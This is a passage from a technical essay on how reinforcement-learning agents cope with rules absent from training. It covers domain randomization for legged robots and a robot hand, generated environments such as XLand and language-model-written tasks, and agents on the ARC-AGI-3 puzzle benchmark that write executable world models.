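In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. The simulated ground consisted only of rigid hills and steps, and a program kept adjusting the terrain so that the controller succeeded 50% to 90% of the time. The robot had no camera input and relied on sensors for its joints and body movement.

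Outdoors, the robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation, rubble and running water. In a forest, a conventional controller often failed on branches, vegetation and mud, while the learned one never failed. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the learned controller also drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

In a more controlled test, the robot carried a 10 kg load, which was 23% of its weight and had never appeared in the simulation. It could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm high, while the conventional controller could not climb any step with the load. The researchers ran ten trials at each height. But these comparisons were between a learned controller and a hand-designed one. Comparing the learned controller with a policy trained on less varied terrain would have better isolated the effect of variation.

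*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a smaller, 12 kg robot. The simulator produced rigid, uneven ground and varied properties such as friction, load and motor strength. The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 80% of attempts on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% on the stairs of a hiking trail, although it had not trained on stairs. Some failures occurred when the robot met a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

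The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, though the training loads went no higher than 6 kg. Here the robot was extrapolating beyond the range of something training had varied, whereas training had never varied how much the ground sank. The load tests used five trials per condition.

### Damaged and unfamiliar bodies

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) went further and varied the robot's body. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. The policy's memory could reach back about 18 seconds and carried over from one attempt to the next. Because the training objective added up rewards over several attempts, the policy could earn more by learning from an early fall.

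They tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs that training had not included, with 1,000 environments for each. The score is the average progress toward a goal, from 0 to 1:

| Policy | G1 | Berkeley Humanoid | Average of ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Same training, simpler recurrent network | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Given the body's measurements, short memory | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
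| Trained on the tested robot itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer handled both humanoids in the table almost perfectly, although each differed from the generated robots it trained on. The Berkeley Humanoid has two slanted hip joints where the generated robots had at most one, so it is close to a new combination. On the G1, some joints are offset in a direction the generator could not represent, so the offset is an unvaried axis. These results are some of the best measured evidence that varying some properties can prepare a policy for a change in another. Variation was not enough by itself, because the simpler network mostly failed with the same training.

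The researchers also damaged or altered real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. The generator had never produced a three-legged robot. Another robot switched from rolling to walking when its wheels locked, then back when they were free again. After the researchers cut off a third robot's lower legs, it stepped in place until it began to move by swinging its thighs widely. The paper reports this delay as seven or eight seconds in one passage and tens of seconds in another.

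Liu and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, without counting attempts or failures. They also list as a limitation that the space of training robots was designed by hand, and suggest that language models might generate tasks instead.

### Learning hidden properties from recent motion

A robot can learn about its surroundings by comparing the movement it commanded with the movement that followed. Kumar and colleagues built their system around this idea. In simulation, the program knows a list $e_t$ of 17 hidden values, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. One network, $g$, compresses the list into eight numbers, $z_t$, which the policy uses to choose its actions. Nobody can supply $e_t$ on a real robot, so a second network, $q$, estimates the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement:

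$$z_t=g(e_t),\qquad \hat z_t=q(x_{t-50},a_{t-50},\dots,x_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's state, $a_t$ is its action, and $\hat z_t$ is the estimate. Training adjusts $q$ to reduce the squared error $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$. When the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, the estimates shifted and stayed shifted while it regained its stride.

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives. They tested on ranges slightly wider than those in training, so the results mix interpolation with mild extrapolation:

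| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Given the true hidden values | 76.2% |
| Estimates the eight compressed numbers | 73.5% |
| Uses no information about hidden values | 62.4% |
| Estimates all 17 values | 56.5% |
| Trained with the eight numbers, but with the estimator removed | 52.1% |

Estimating the compressed numbers worked much better than estimating all 17 values. Kumar and colleagues point out that different properties can have identical effects on what the robot senses. It is then impossible to tell from the robot's recent movement which property is responsible, but the policy doesn't need that information to respond.

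Explicitly estimating hidden properties can still help when there are few of them. In *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns a model of its environment and estimates one or two named properties, such as mass or friction. It averaged 669 points over five simulated tasks, compared with 473 for the same kind of agent without the estimates.

The robot hand learned to store this kind of information without being explicitly trained to. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of an episode, the network did little better than guessing, but after a few seconds its accuracy exceeded 80%. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning faces. In the block task, policies trained on wider ranges stored more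 about the block's size, with accuracy rising from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for the widest of the four tested.

### How a glove can resemble a different cube

If the rubber glove is half a millimetre thick, two gloved fingers on opposite sides of a 57 mm cube are as far apart as bare fingers holding a 58 mm cube. By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, so the policy was trained with that spacing.

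The glove also changes the grip. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can hold up a cube of mass $m$ if friction supports its weight:

$$2cF\ge mg,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F\ge\frac{mg}{2c}$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is gravity. With $c=0.5$, a 90-gram cube needs about 0.88 newtons from each finger. If the glove doubles $c$ to 1, the cube needs only 0.44 newtons, the same as a 45-gram cube in a bare hand. Training had varied both the friction of the hand and the mass of the cube, from 36 to 158 grams, so the policy can find a suitable grip even without distinguishing a glove from a lighter cube. If the rubber also makes the fingers harder to bend, the effect resembles a stiffer joint, and training had varied joint stiffness too.

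We can make the general point more precise. Let $\nu$ be the rule set after an unlisted change, and let $\mu^*$ be a similar rule set from training. Assume that both have the same rewards and starting states. Now run the policy under both, side by side. Suppose that whenever the two runs have matched so far, we can arrange for the next states to match too with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, without changing the probabilities within either run. While the runs match, even a policy with memory has the same history in both and can take the same action. The chance that they have separated within $T$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If the return always lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

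$$|J(\pi,\nu)-J(\pi,\mu^*)|\le R_{\max}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the expected returns differ by less than a tenth of $R_{\max}$. The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer, but a real policy can often correct small deviations before they add up. The policy must already perform well under $\mu^*$.

The walking robots may also have coped because the new conditions resembled variations they had trained on. A locked knee is like a joint with almost no range, and Liu and colleagues varied joint limits widely. Vegetation that tugs at a leg is somewhat like the random pushes that Lee and colleagues applied in training. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the situations the robot will meet.

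No one in these studies tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by measuring the thickness and friction of a gloved finger, simulating a bare hand with the same values, and comparing the policy's success in the two cases. They could then repeat the test with changes that no setting of the simulator can imitate.

### Changes with no counterpart in training

One of Byrd and colleagues' tasks can be turned into such a change. A simulated robot arm has to place heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. The arm cannot observe mass directly but can infer it from how an object moves. Their agent scored 555 on this task, while the version without explicit estimates scored 168.

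Now suppose that the rule reverses after training, so that heavy objects belong on the right, but every object still moves as before. If the policy observes only movement, its history has the same probability under either rule, so it can't detect the reversal however much it remembers. If each object ends up on one side or the other, a policy that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and a more accurate policy would do even worse. The generator varied mass but never the rule that connects mass to the goal, so no value of mass can have the same effect as the reversal.

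In other cases, the evidence is available but the policy has not learned in training how to use it. For example, a repair might accidentally swap the wires to a robot's left and right motors. When the policy sends the command $(1,0)$ to move only the left leg, only the right leg moves, as if the command were $(0,1)$. A generator that varies motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 can only turn $(1,0)$ into commands between $(0.9,0)$ and $(1.1,0)$. The policy might respond to the missing movement on the left as it would to a weak motor, by sending a stronger command, which would make the problem worse. An engineer would notice the swap after one step and could easily fix it by swapping the commands.

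None of the demonstrations on real robots included a change of this kind. The researchers altered bodies, surfaces and loads, but the robot's goal stayed the same, and it could still achieve that goal with more effort or a different gait. Even for the Rubik's cube, separate software planned the moves, not the policy. If a hidden gear made the bottom face turn whenever the top one did, that software would also be wrong, because its programmers wrote in the rules of an ordinary cube.

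### The price of wide ranges

Wider ranges may make unlisted changes more likely to resemble something familiar, but they can also make a policy too cautious. In the grid world with the red key, always taking the short route was the better fixed choice when slipperiness went no higher than 0.3. If that limit rises to 0.6, the short route's average falls to 0.70, below the dry route's 0.80. A policy that cannot test the ice will then always take the dry route, even when the ice is safe.

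A policy with access to the ice's slipperiness would average about 0.83 over the wider range, 0.033 more than the best fixed choice. That advantage is twice as large as in the narrower range. Wider ranges therefore also increase the benefit of learning to use memory, which fits the finding that the robot hand stored more information after wider training.

The robots show the same drawback. Kumar and colleagues describe their policy without information about hidden values as very conservative; in simulation it covered 1.13 metres on average, against 1.34 for the adaptive policy. Even with memory, Lee and colleagues' robot moved conservatively because it could not see the ground, and they note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to. Wide variation can also prevent learning altogether, as it did for the CausalWorld agents trained with everything varied at once.

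The drawbacks of randomization depend partly on how the generator chooses values within a range. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength could vary from 8 to 20. Agents that practised evenly over the whole range failed with weak engines. Those that practised only between 8 and 11, where landing is hardest, did better across the full range. The researchers then built a generator that gives an agent more practice in settings where it behaves differently than in a reference environment. In a puck-pushing task, agents trained with this generator did better than agents trained with uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. Agents trained with uniform sampling lost useful behaviour they had learned earlier.

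Sometimes an agent does better if it trains without the variation it will face. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of agent on 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. One trained and was tested in the same noisy game, in which a move could occasionally lead to a normally impossible position. The other trained without the noise and faced it only in the test. In several variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher. They also scored higher in some games where Pac-Man's ghosts could teleport, although they had trained only with ghosts that moved normally. The effect is named after learning tennis indoors, away from the wind.

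The effect was more common when both agents had tried similar actions in the same situations during training. When their experience differed more, the agents trained on the noisy game tended to do better. Training without noise can therefore make a skill easier to learn, but it helps little in situations the agent never met during that training.

These were small grid games, and most of the agents stored a value for each action in each situation, so the result may not carry over to robots with large networks. Each agent also trained either entirely with the noise or entirely without it. A designer can instead teach the basic skill in a clean environment and add variation later, as automatic domain randomization does by starting from a single environment.

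## Can a generator produce kinds of change its designer never thought of?

The robots performed best when a new condition resembled something their simulators varied, and people had chosen what the simulators could vary. Some researchers reply that nobody has to list those variations by hand. A designer can write a small language for rules and have a program combine its parts, or generate rules with an evolutionary algorithm, a language model or a learned simulator. These generators do produce rules that no person wrote down, but each one keeps something fixed, and researchers have rarely measured what happens when the fixed part changes.

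### Games assembled from simple statements

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D playground built at the AI company DeepMind. A program writes the games from about 200 simple statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". It joins up to three statements with "and", and a player's goal can include up to three of these combinations as alternative ways to score. The player earns a point for every time step in which its goal is true. Hide and seek takes only one statement per player, because the seeker scores while it sees the opponent and the hider scores while the opponent can't see it.

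With three alternatives of three statements each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles also has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. Nobody thought of all these games individually, so in a weak sense the generator already goes beyond what its designers imagined. But every player has the same controls, sees the world in the same format and moves in the same way. The gadgets for freezing and removing things always work the same way, and objects have similar physical properties. Apart from layouts and opponents, the games differ mostly in what counts as success.

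Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The agent therefore trained only on tasks where random actions did badly and where it reliably beat random actions but seldom scored highly. In one comparison, removing this filter cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%.

The final agent faced 11,746 test tasks with new games and worlds, and earned some reward in every one that a person could solve. This is a weak test, since one rewarded time step out of 900 is enough to pass. On 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, the agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900.

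### Changes that the XLand generator never produced

Some of the hand-made tasks, along with a separate experiment on changing goals, went outside what the generator produced in training:

| Test | What training contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target is on a higher floor with no ramp | Worlds with ramps to the higher floors | The agent made a ramp from a loose slab |
| Several floors, each needing a new ramp | The same | Never scored |
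| The goal changes during the episode | One goal per episode | Nearly the same score as an agent starting afresh |
| A chasm that nobody can climb out of | No inescapable places | Fell in and never scored |

In the first test, the agent threw objects around until, about five seconds in, a slab landed against the upper floor. It froze the slab in place and walked up. Both this world and the one with the chasm differed from training in a way the generator never produced, but trial and error could help the agent only where its errors were reversible. A bad throw did no harm, so the agent could keep trying until something worked, but it could not recover from its first mistake at the chasm.

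The slab example is a single case study without a success rate. Performance on changing goals is better measured, with 500 tasks, but the agent could read its new goal, so it didn't have to discover that anything had changed.

Stooke and colleagues also let the agent keep learning on selected hand-made tasks for 100 million steps each. Its scores rose by 340% on average, and it learned to lead another player to a chosen floor, which it had never managed before. Agents that started from scratch mostly scored nothing after the same amount of practice, so broad training had made new tasks much easier to learn. The extra practice took about 30 minutes of computing, but at XLand's normal speed it would have taken about five months, which is too long for a robot that meets a new rule after deployment.

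### Rules that transform objects

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, which added "production rules" that change how the world responds to actions. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide all or part of a rule from the player. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, including some very odd ones. In one hand-written task, any object the player looks at disappears, so the best strategy is to keep looking at the sky.

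A language like this could produce something close to the grid world's closing door, even if its designer had never imagined one. A sphere might take some time to roll down a slope, then reach a cube and trigger a rule that replaces both with a slab blocking the path. Combining familiar parts can therefore create a new kind of change. But no production rule can swap the player's controls or alter the format of the player's observations, because the language has no terms for either.

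The trained network, called the Adaptive Agent, gets several tries at each task. The world resets between tries, but the agent keeps its memory. Extra tries improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. According to the project's website, *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, four of these tasks look identical at the start, so the agent has to experiment to learn which rules apply.

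The agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Models trained on this pool did better on new tasks than models trained on a pool of 200 million. But each game fixes the goal and the production rules, so the larger pool contained at most 500,000 combinations of goal and rules. The other tasks placed the same games in different worlds.

The hand-made tasks are mostly written in the same rule language as the training tasks, so they test unusual combinations more than kinds of change the designer never listed. But the agent still failed some that people could solve. In "Spacer tool", two objects must come together, but the player destroys either one by touching it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. Redhardt and colleagues similarly found that networks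 did worse on parts that had rarely appeared in training.

The number of tries in training also mattered. Agents trained with at most six tries per task stopped improving after 13 tries. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 and lengthened the agents' memory, the agents kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour.

However, the agent could use demonstrations, at least short ones, even though its training never included them. It did better on the hand-made tasks after a more practised copy of it had controlled its body during the first try. Early tests with human demonstrations succeeded on some tasks, but the demonstrations could not overcome the limits of what the agent had trained on.

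### Random decision problems

XLand still reflects its designers' preference for coloured shapes and ramps. One way to remove such preferences is to fill in a Markov decision process at random. AnyMDP, a 2025 project by Fan Wang and colleagues, generates tables that list where each action leads from each state and what reward it brings. A network trains on a very large number of these tables and learns to handle a new one from its own experience, without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues report that the network can generalize to tasks outside its training set, but that this may require more diverse training tasks and longer adaptation.

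A small calculation suggests why adaptation might take longer. Suppose a world has 16 states and four actions, and each action always leads from a given state to the same next state. A table of these next states has 64 entries with 16 possible values each, so there are $16^{64}=2^{256}$ possible tables. About $2^{46}$ of them describe a four-by-four grid with moves in four directions, counting every way of naming the cells and moves. A uniform draw therefore produces such a grid with probability of about $2^{-210}$.

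A learner trained on uniform draws has no reason to expect that moving left undoes moving right, so it has to try all 64 combinations of state and action. A person who recognizes the grid can work out most of them after a few moves. When the generator makes fewer assumptions, the agent can assume less about a new world. This is also true of AnyMDP's procedure, although it is more selective than a uniform draw.

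Even here, the world is still a table of states, the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and success is a number from the table.

### What ten billion random programs would contain

The least restricted generator would let the rules be any computer program, so anything a computer can simulate would have a non-zero probability. This would answer the objection that a learner whose prior gives closing doors zero probability can never learn about them. However, those non-zero probabilities can be too small to be useful.

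Suppose that the generator writes programs as random bits, in a language where each program marks its own end. A rule whose shortest program has $L$ bits then appears with probability of about $2^{-L}$. Longer programs with the same effect raise this only by a constant factor. Among $N$ independently drawn environments, the chance that the rule appears at least once is

$$1-\big(1-2^{-L}\big)^N\approx 1-e^{-N\,2^{-L}}$$

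Ten billion environments is about $2^{33.2}$, so a 33-bit rule has roughly a 69% chance of appearing in at least one of them, and a 43-bit rule has about a 0.1% chance. Doubling the number of environments extends training's reach to rules only one bit longer.

Thirty-three bits is only enough to specify five choices from 100 options each. The line `if t-t_open==3: door='shut'` has 27 characters, so typing at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would produce it with a probability of about $2^{-177}$. The same rule can be written in other ways, but not nearly enough to make up the difference between 177 bits and 33. A generator that went through every string of bits in order of length, leaving nothing to chance, would still have used up 8.6 billion environments by the time it finished the 32-bit strings, so bad luck is not the main problem.

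A better language makes some rules much shorter. With a built-in command for closing things after a delay, the door rule would take only a few bits. But a designer who adds that command has already thought of delayed closing. In theory, switching between two general-purpose languages changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. But with a limit of 33 bits, even a 200-bit translator is too long.

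The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) consider it a useful ideal for measuring environments but not a practical measure, partly because the length of a real program depends heavily on the language and its libraries.

The calculation limits only what training can contain. A learner may still cope with many rules it never practised if they belong to a familiar family, as with the cellular automata and the regression tasks. The 33-bit limit matters most for long rules that have little in common with the short ones.

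### Evolving environments

Evolution can reach longer rules by building them up in stages. Suppose a 60-bit rule consists of six ten-bit parts. Drawing the whole rule at random takes about $2^{60}$ attempts, or a billion billion. If the generator can recognize and keep each correct part, it needs about 1,024 attempts per part, or roughly 6,100 in all. This works only if every intermediate stage looks worth keeping.

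POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues presented in 2019, works this way. It makes small changes to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on another, since a skill learned on one may solve a problem on the other. The courses can become very difficult, but they are always made up of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and the reward is always for moving forward. Lehman was later lead author of the paper criticizing "anticipate-and-train".

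Stooke and colleagues describe a 2008 system by Togelius and Schmidhuber that evolved the rules of games, favouring games in which random players scored poorly and trained players scored highly. This is a sensible test of whether a game is worth learning, but it would discard rules that the trained player couldn't yet handle, including some that might matter after deployment.

### Letting a language model write the rules

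Language models can write entire environments as code. OMNI-EPIC, published in 2024 by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, uses a language model to invent a task, program it and write the test for success. It also checks whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues list several newer collections of generated environments. GG-Bench environments average about 127 lines of Python, and AutoEnv environments about 970. EnvScaler varies the software tools an agent can use, with about 19 actions per environment, so even the action set can change.

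A language model writes a program piece by piece. If the pieces are $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the probability of the whole program is

$$q=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of the next piece given what comes before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for the closing door has 12 pieces and the model gives each a probability of one half. Then $q=2^{-12}$, and ten billion attempts would produce the line about 2.4 million times. Random typing would almost certainly never produce it.

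A language model can easily write doors that swing shut because they are common in text and code. Other people have described much of what any one designer forgets. A model asked about hazards for Langley's underwater vehicle could well suggest kelp in the propellers. It could also add a mechanism that a simulator lacks, such as a battery that drains with each action and weakens the motors. This addresses the complaint that designers must think of everything themselves.

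But the model's prior only changes which rules the generator is unlikely to produce. Suppose another rule is just as long, but two of its 12 pieces each have a probability of one in a million. The chance of finding it in ten billion attempts is then about one in 100,000. Such a rule might be that a door shuts only after the agent has turned left a prime number of times. Nobody would build that door on purpose, but a software bug could cause behavior just as strange.

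A language model may also be unlikely to generate a rule because the rule depends on facts that nobody has published. It could easily propose a power cut that darkens San Francisco's traffic lights. Without knowing how Waymo's cars requested confirmation, it would be much less likely to include the backlog of requests that stopped them. An opponent who wants an agent to fail could look for changes that the model rarely proposes.

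OMNI-EPIC asks a language model for tasks that differ from earlier ones, which should reduce repetition and produce less obvious ideas. But a model from the same family also filters the tasks by how interesting they seem, and it may reject a rule that looks pointless. Each environment must also run as code, accept the agent's actions and contain a test for success. If the language model misjudges what would count as success after a rule change, the agent will learn to satisfy the wrong test.

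### Worlds from a learned simulator

A learned world model is a network trained on recordings of other worlds to predict what the agent will observe next, so nobody has to write the rules. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, creates an interactive 3D world from a written description. The user can ask for events while it runs, such as a change in the weather, so conditions can change during an episode.

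Such a request could name a change that no programmer had prepared for. But in their comparison, Zhang and colleagues list Genie 3 as having no reward signal, so somebody has to add the scoring. They also do not mark it as consistent. Inconsistency is a more serious problem for learning rules, because an agent can't learn how a key works if the same key behaves differently a minute later.

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside learned worlds. For each of seven video games, they recorded a million steps of play by expert, half-trained and random players on 200 levels. They used the recordings to train a world model and a separate network that predicted rewards and when episodes would end. The agent then practised inside the world model. Half the time, it returned to starting points where earlier practice had gone better than it predicted,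 a sign that it still had more to learn there.

On new levels of the real games, these agents beat all the methods that learned directly from the recordings. They scored 5.78 on Jumper, for example, against 3.92 for the best alternative. Much of this gain came from choosing the starting points carefully, because agents that practised from random ones scored only 4.11.

The new levels had the same mechanics as the old ones, so the experiment measured transfer to new layouts, not new rules. Every imagined episode also began from a recorded scene. If keys always work in the recordings, nothing in this method is designed to produce a key that stops working. The world model might generate one by mistake, but nothing would make it apply the new rule consistently. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined scenes depends on the diversity of the recordings.

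### The argument for more environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents will generalize only if researchers expand the range of rule sets, and that the field often confuses this with two other ways of adding training data. "Trajectory scaling" adds recordings of play in the same environment on similar tasks. "Task scaling" adds new goals, constraints or starting conditions without changing the environment. "Environment scaling", the kind they call for, changes how the world behaves by altering the available actions, their effects, the observations or the feedback. By these definitions, the first version of XLand mostly scaled tasks, and adding production rules made XLand scale environments.

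They also propose a way to tell whether two environments, $E$ and $E'$, really differ for an agent:

$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\,P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps. $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the supremum makes $d$ the largest difference that any policy in the set $\Pi$ can expose. If $d$ is zero, the environments behave the same under every policy in $\Pi$, however much their code differs. In the grid world, a policy that opens the door and waits four steps would reveal whether the door closes. $d$ is a better guide to variety than the number of environments, since a generator can write a billion programs that all behave alike.

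Their argument against relying on task scaling uses another quantity. Let $V(E)$ be the agent's average return in environment $E$ after a fixed amount of adaptation, and let $E_0$ be the one environment it trained in. The mismatch is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\big[\,|V(E)-V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

where $p(E)$ is the distribution of environments that the generator produces. Practice in $E_0$ improves $V(E_0)$, and nothing guarantees that it improves the average over $p(E)$.

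The conclusion is right, but $\Delta$ is an awkward measure of failure. An agent that always chooses the best route in the grid world earns 1 on safe ice and 0.80 on slippery ice, so its returns differ even though it makes no mistakes. Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return in each environment would avoid this problem.

A greater difficulty is that the same argument applies to $p(E)$. If deployment brings an environment that the generator cannot produce, improving the average over $p(E)$ does not guarantee any improvement there either. Zhang and colleagues show why one environment may not be enough, but they do not show that training on a larger collection prepares an agent for environments outside it. Their position paper has no transfer experiment of its own.

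The XLand results support part of their case. A larger pool of tasks helped with new tasks from the same generator, and broad training made later learning faster. On tasks from outside the generator, the agent adjusted to a changed goal and improvised one ramp, but it failed at the chasm and when it needed several ramps. LocoFormer's success on robot bodies that its generator couldn't build is stronger evidence, though the commands and the goal of walking stayed familiar. These are only a few cases, and the systems differ in almost everything else, so I wouldn't read them as a trend.

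Zhang and colleagues concede that many products don't need agents that can cope with arbitrary worlds. If the rules of a deployment are stable, adding tasks within those rules may be enough, and agents may learn more from a few carefully built environments than from many unreliable ones. They also accept that agents can learn to exploit quirks in artificial environments. For a known deployment, they suggest training on a "local neighborhood" of variants that preserve its basic way of interacting. Someone still has to decide what belongs in that neighborhood, and the paper's only examples are layouts, entities and the way observations appear.

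## Can an agent work out rules that it was never told?

Every generator leaves out some rules, but an agent may still cope with a missing rule if it can work it out during use. In principle, this requires much less from training than covering the rules in advance. With the cellular automata, for example, 32 well-chosen observations were enough to identify one rule out of 4.3 billion.

Real agents fall well short of this ideal because they can't consider every candidate rule and may choose experiments that rule out very little. But a language model can propose a few plausible rules at a time, and since March 2026 researchers have had a demanding test of how well that works.

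### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what its actions do or what counts as winning.

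Each game has several mechanics and a series of levels. The first level is easy and shows the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on ideas that people understand without schooling, such as persistent objects, simple geometry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

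Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a contest. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

$$S=\min\Big(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent takes, and $h$ is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. The official test stops at five times the baseline, where the agent would score 4%. Unfinished levels score nothing, later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between them.

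Most people would score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could keep a game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From 0.5% to 100%

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games at launch in March, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

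Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

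ARC Prize now tests models both ways. The table gives the main official results:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

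ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. Each is the best result in its harness, and the two came from different settings for how much the model thinks. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second, where it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game.

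*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that ARC Prize announced on December 4 along with the results of its contest. The winning entries can run offline, without calling a large commercial model. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100%, remains unclaimed.

### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can make its guesses about a game testable by writing them as a program. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that has a language model do this. An earlier system, which Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes, works in much the same way:

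1. Decide what the picture contains, such as which cells form an object and which of its properties can change.
2. Write a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state.
3. Replay every past action in the program, compare the predictions with what really happened, and fix the program wherever they differ.
4. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that should win. This uses up no moves in the real game.
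5. Carry out the plan while watching for wrong predictions. After one, return to the first or second step with the new evidence.

Rodionov's agent also tries to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules, because a simpler rule that fits the same evidence is more likely to hold in new situations.

The program $f$ passes the replay test if $f(s_t,a_t)=s_{t+1}$ at every recorded step $t$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action. Passing shows only that the program fits what the agent has seen, and many different programs may pass.

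The grid world with the closing door shows how the procedure could help. Suppose the agent can see the whole grid and has only met doors that stay open. Its program passes every replay, and the agent sets off along the dry route. Three steps after it turns the key, it sees the door close and can stop instead of walking on. The door may have a timer, or it may close when the agent gets too far from the lock. To find out, the agent can go back, turn the key again and stand still for three steps. If the door still closes, distance was not the cause. Once the agent adds a timer to its program, the search will find that only the short route gets through the door in time.

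The generator does not need to include closing doors for this to work. The agent can compare its predictions with outcomes to detect any change that affects what it observes. It can then repair its program if it can think of the right rule and express it in code.

The ice would be harder to work out, because exact replay assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and on ice the agent slides only some of the time. The program would need to predict probabilities, which take many trials to estimate. The dry route is better once the chance of sliding exceeds 0.2, but even at 0.2, an agent that crossed the practice strip ten times would have about an 11% chance of never sliding.

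### Does the agent need a program?

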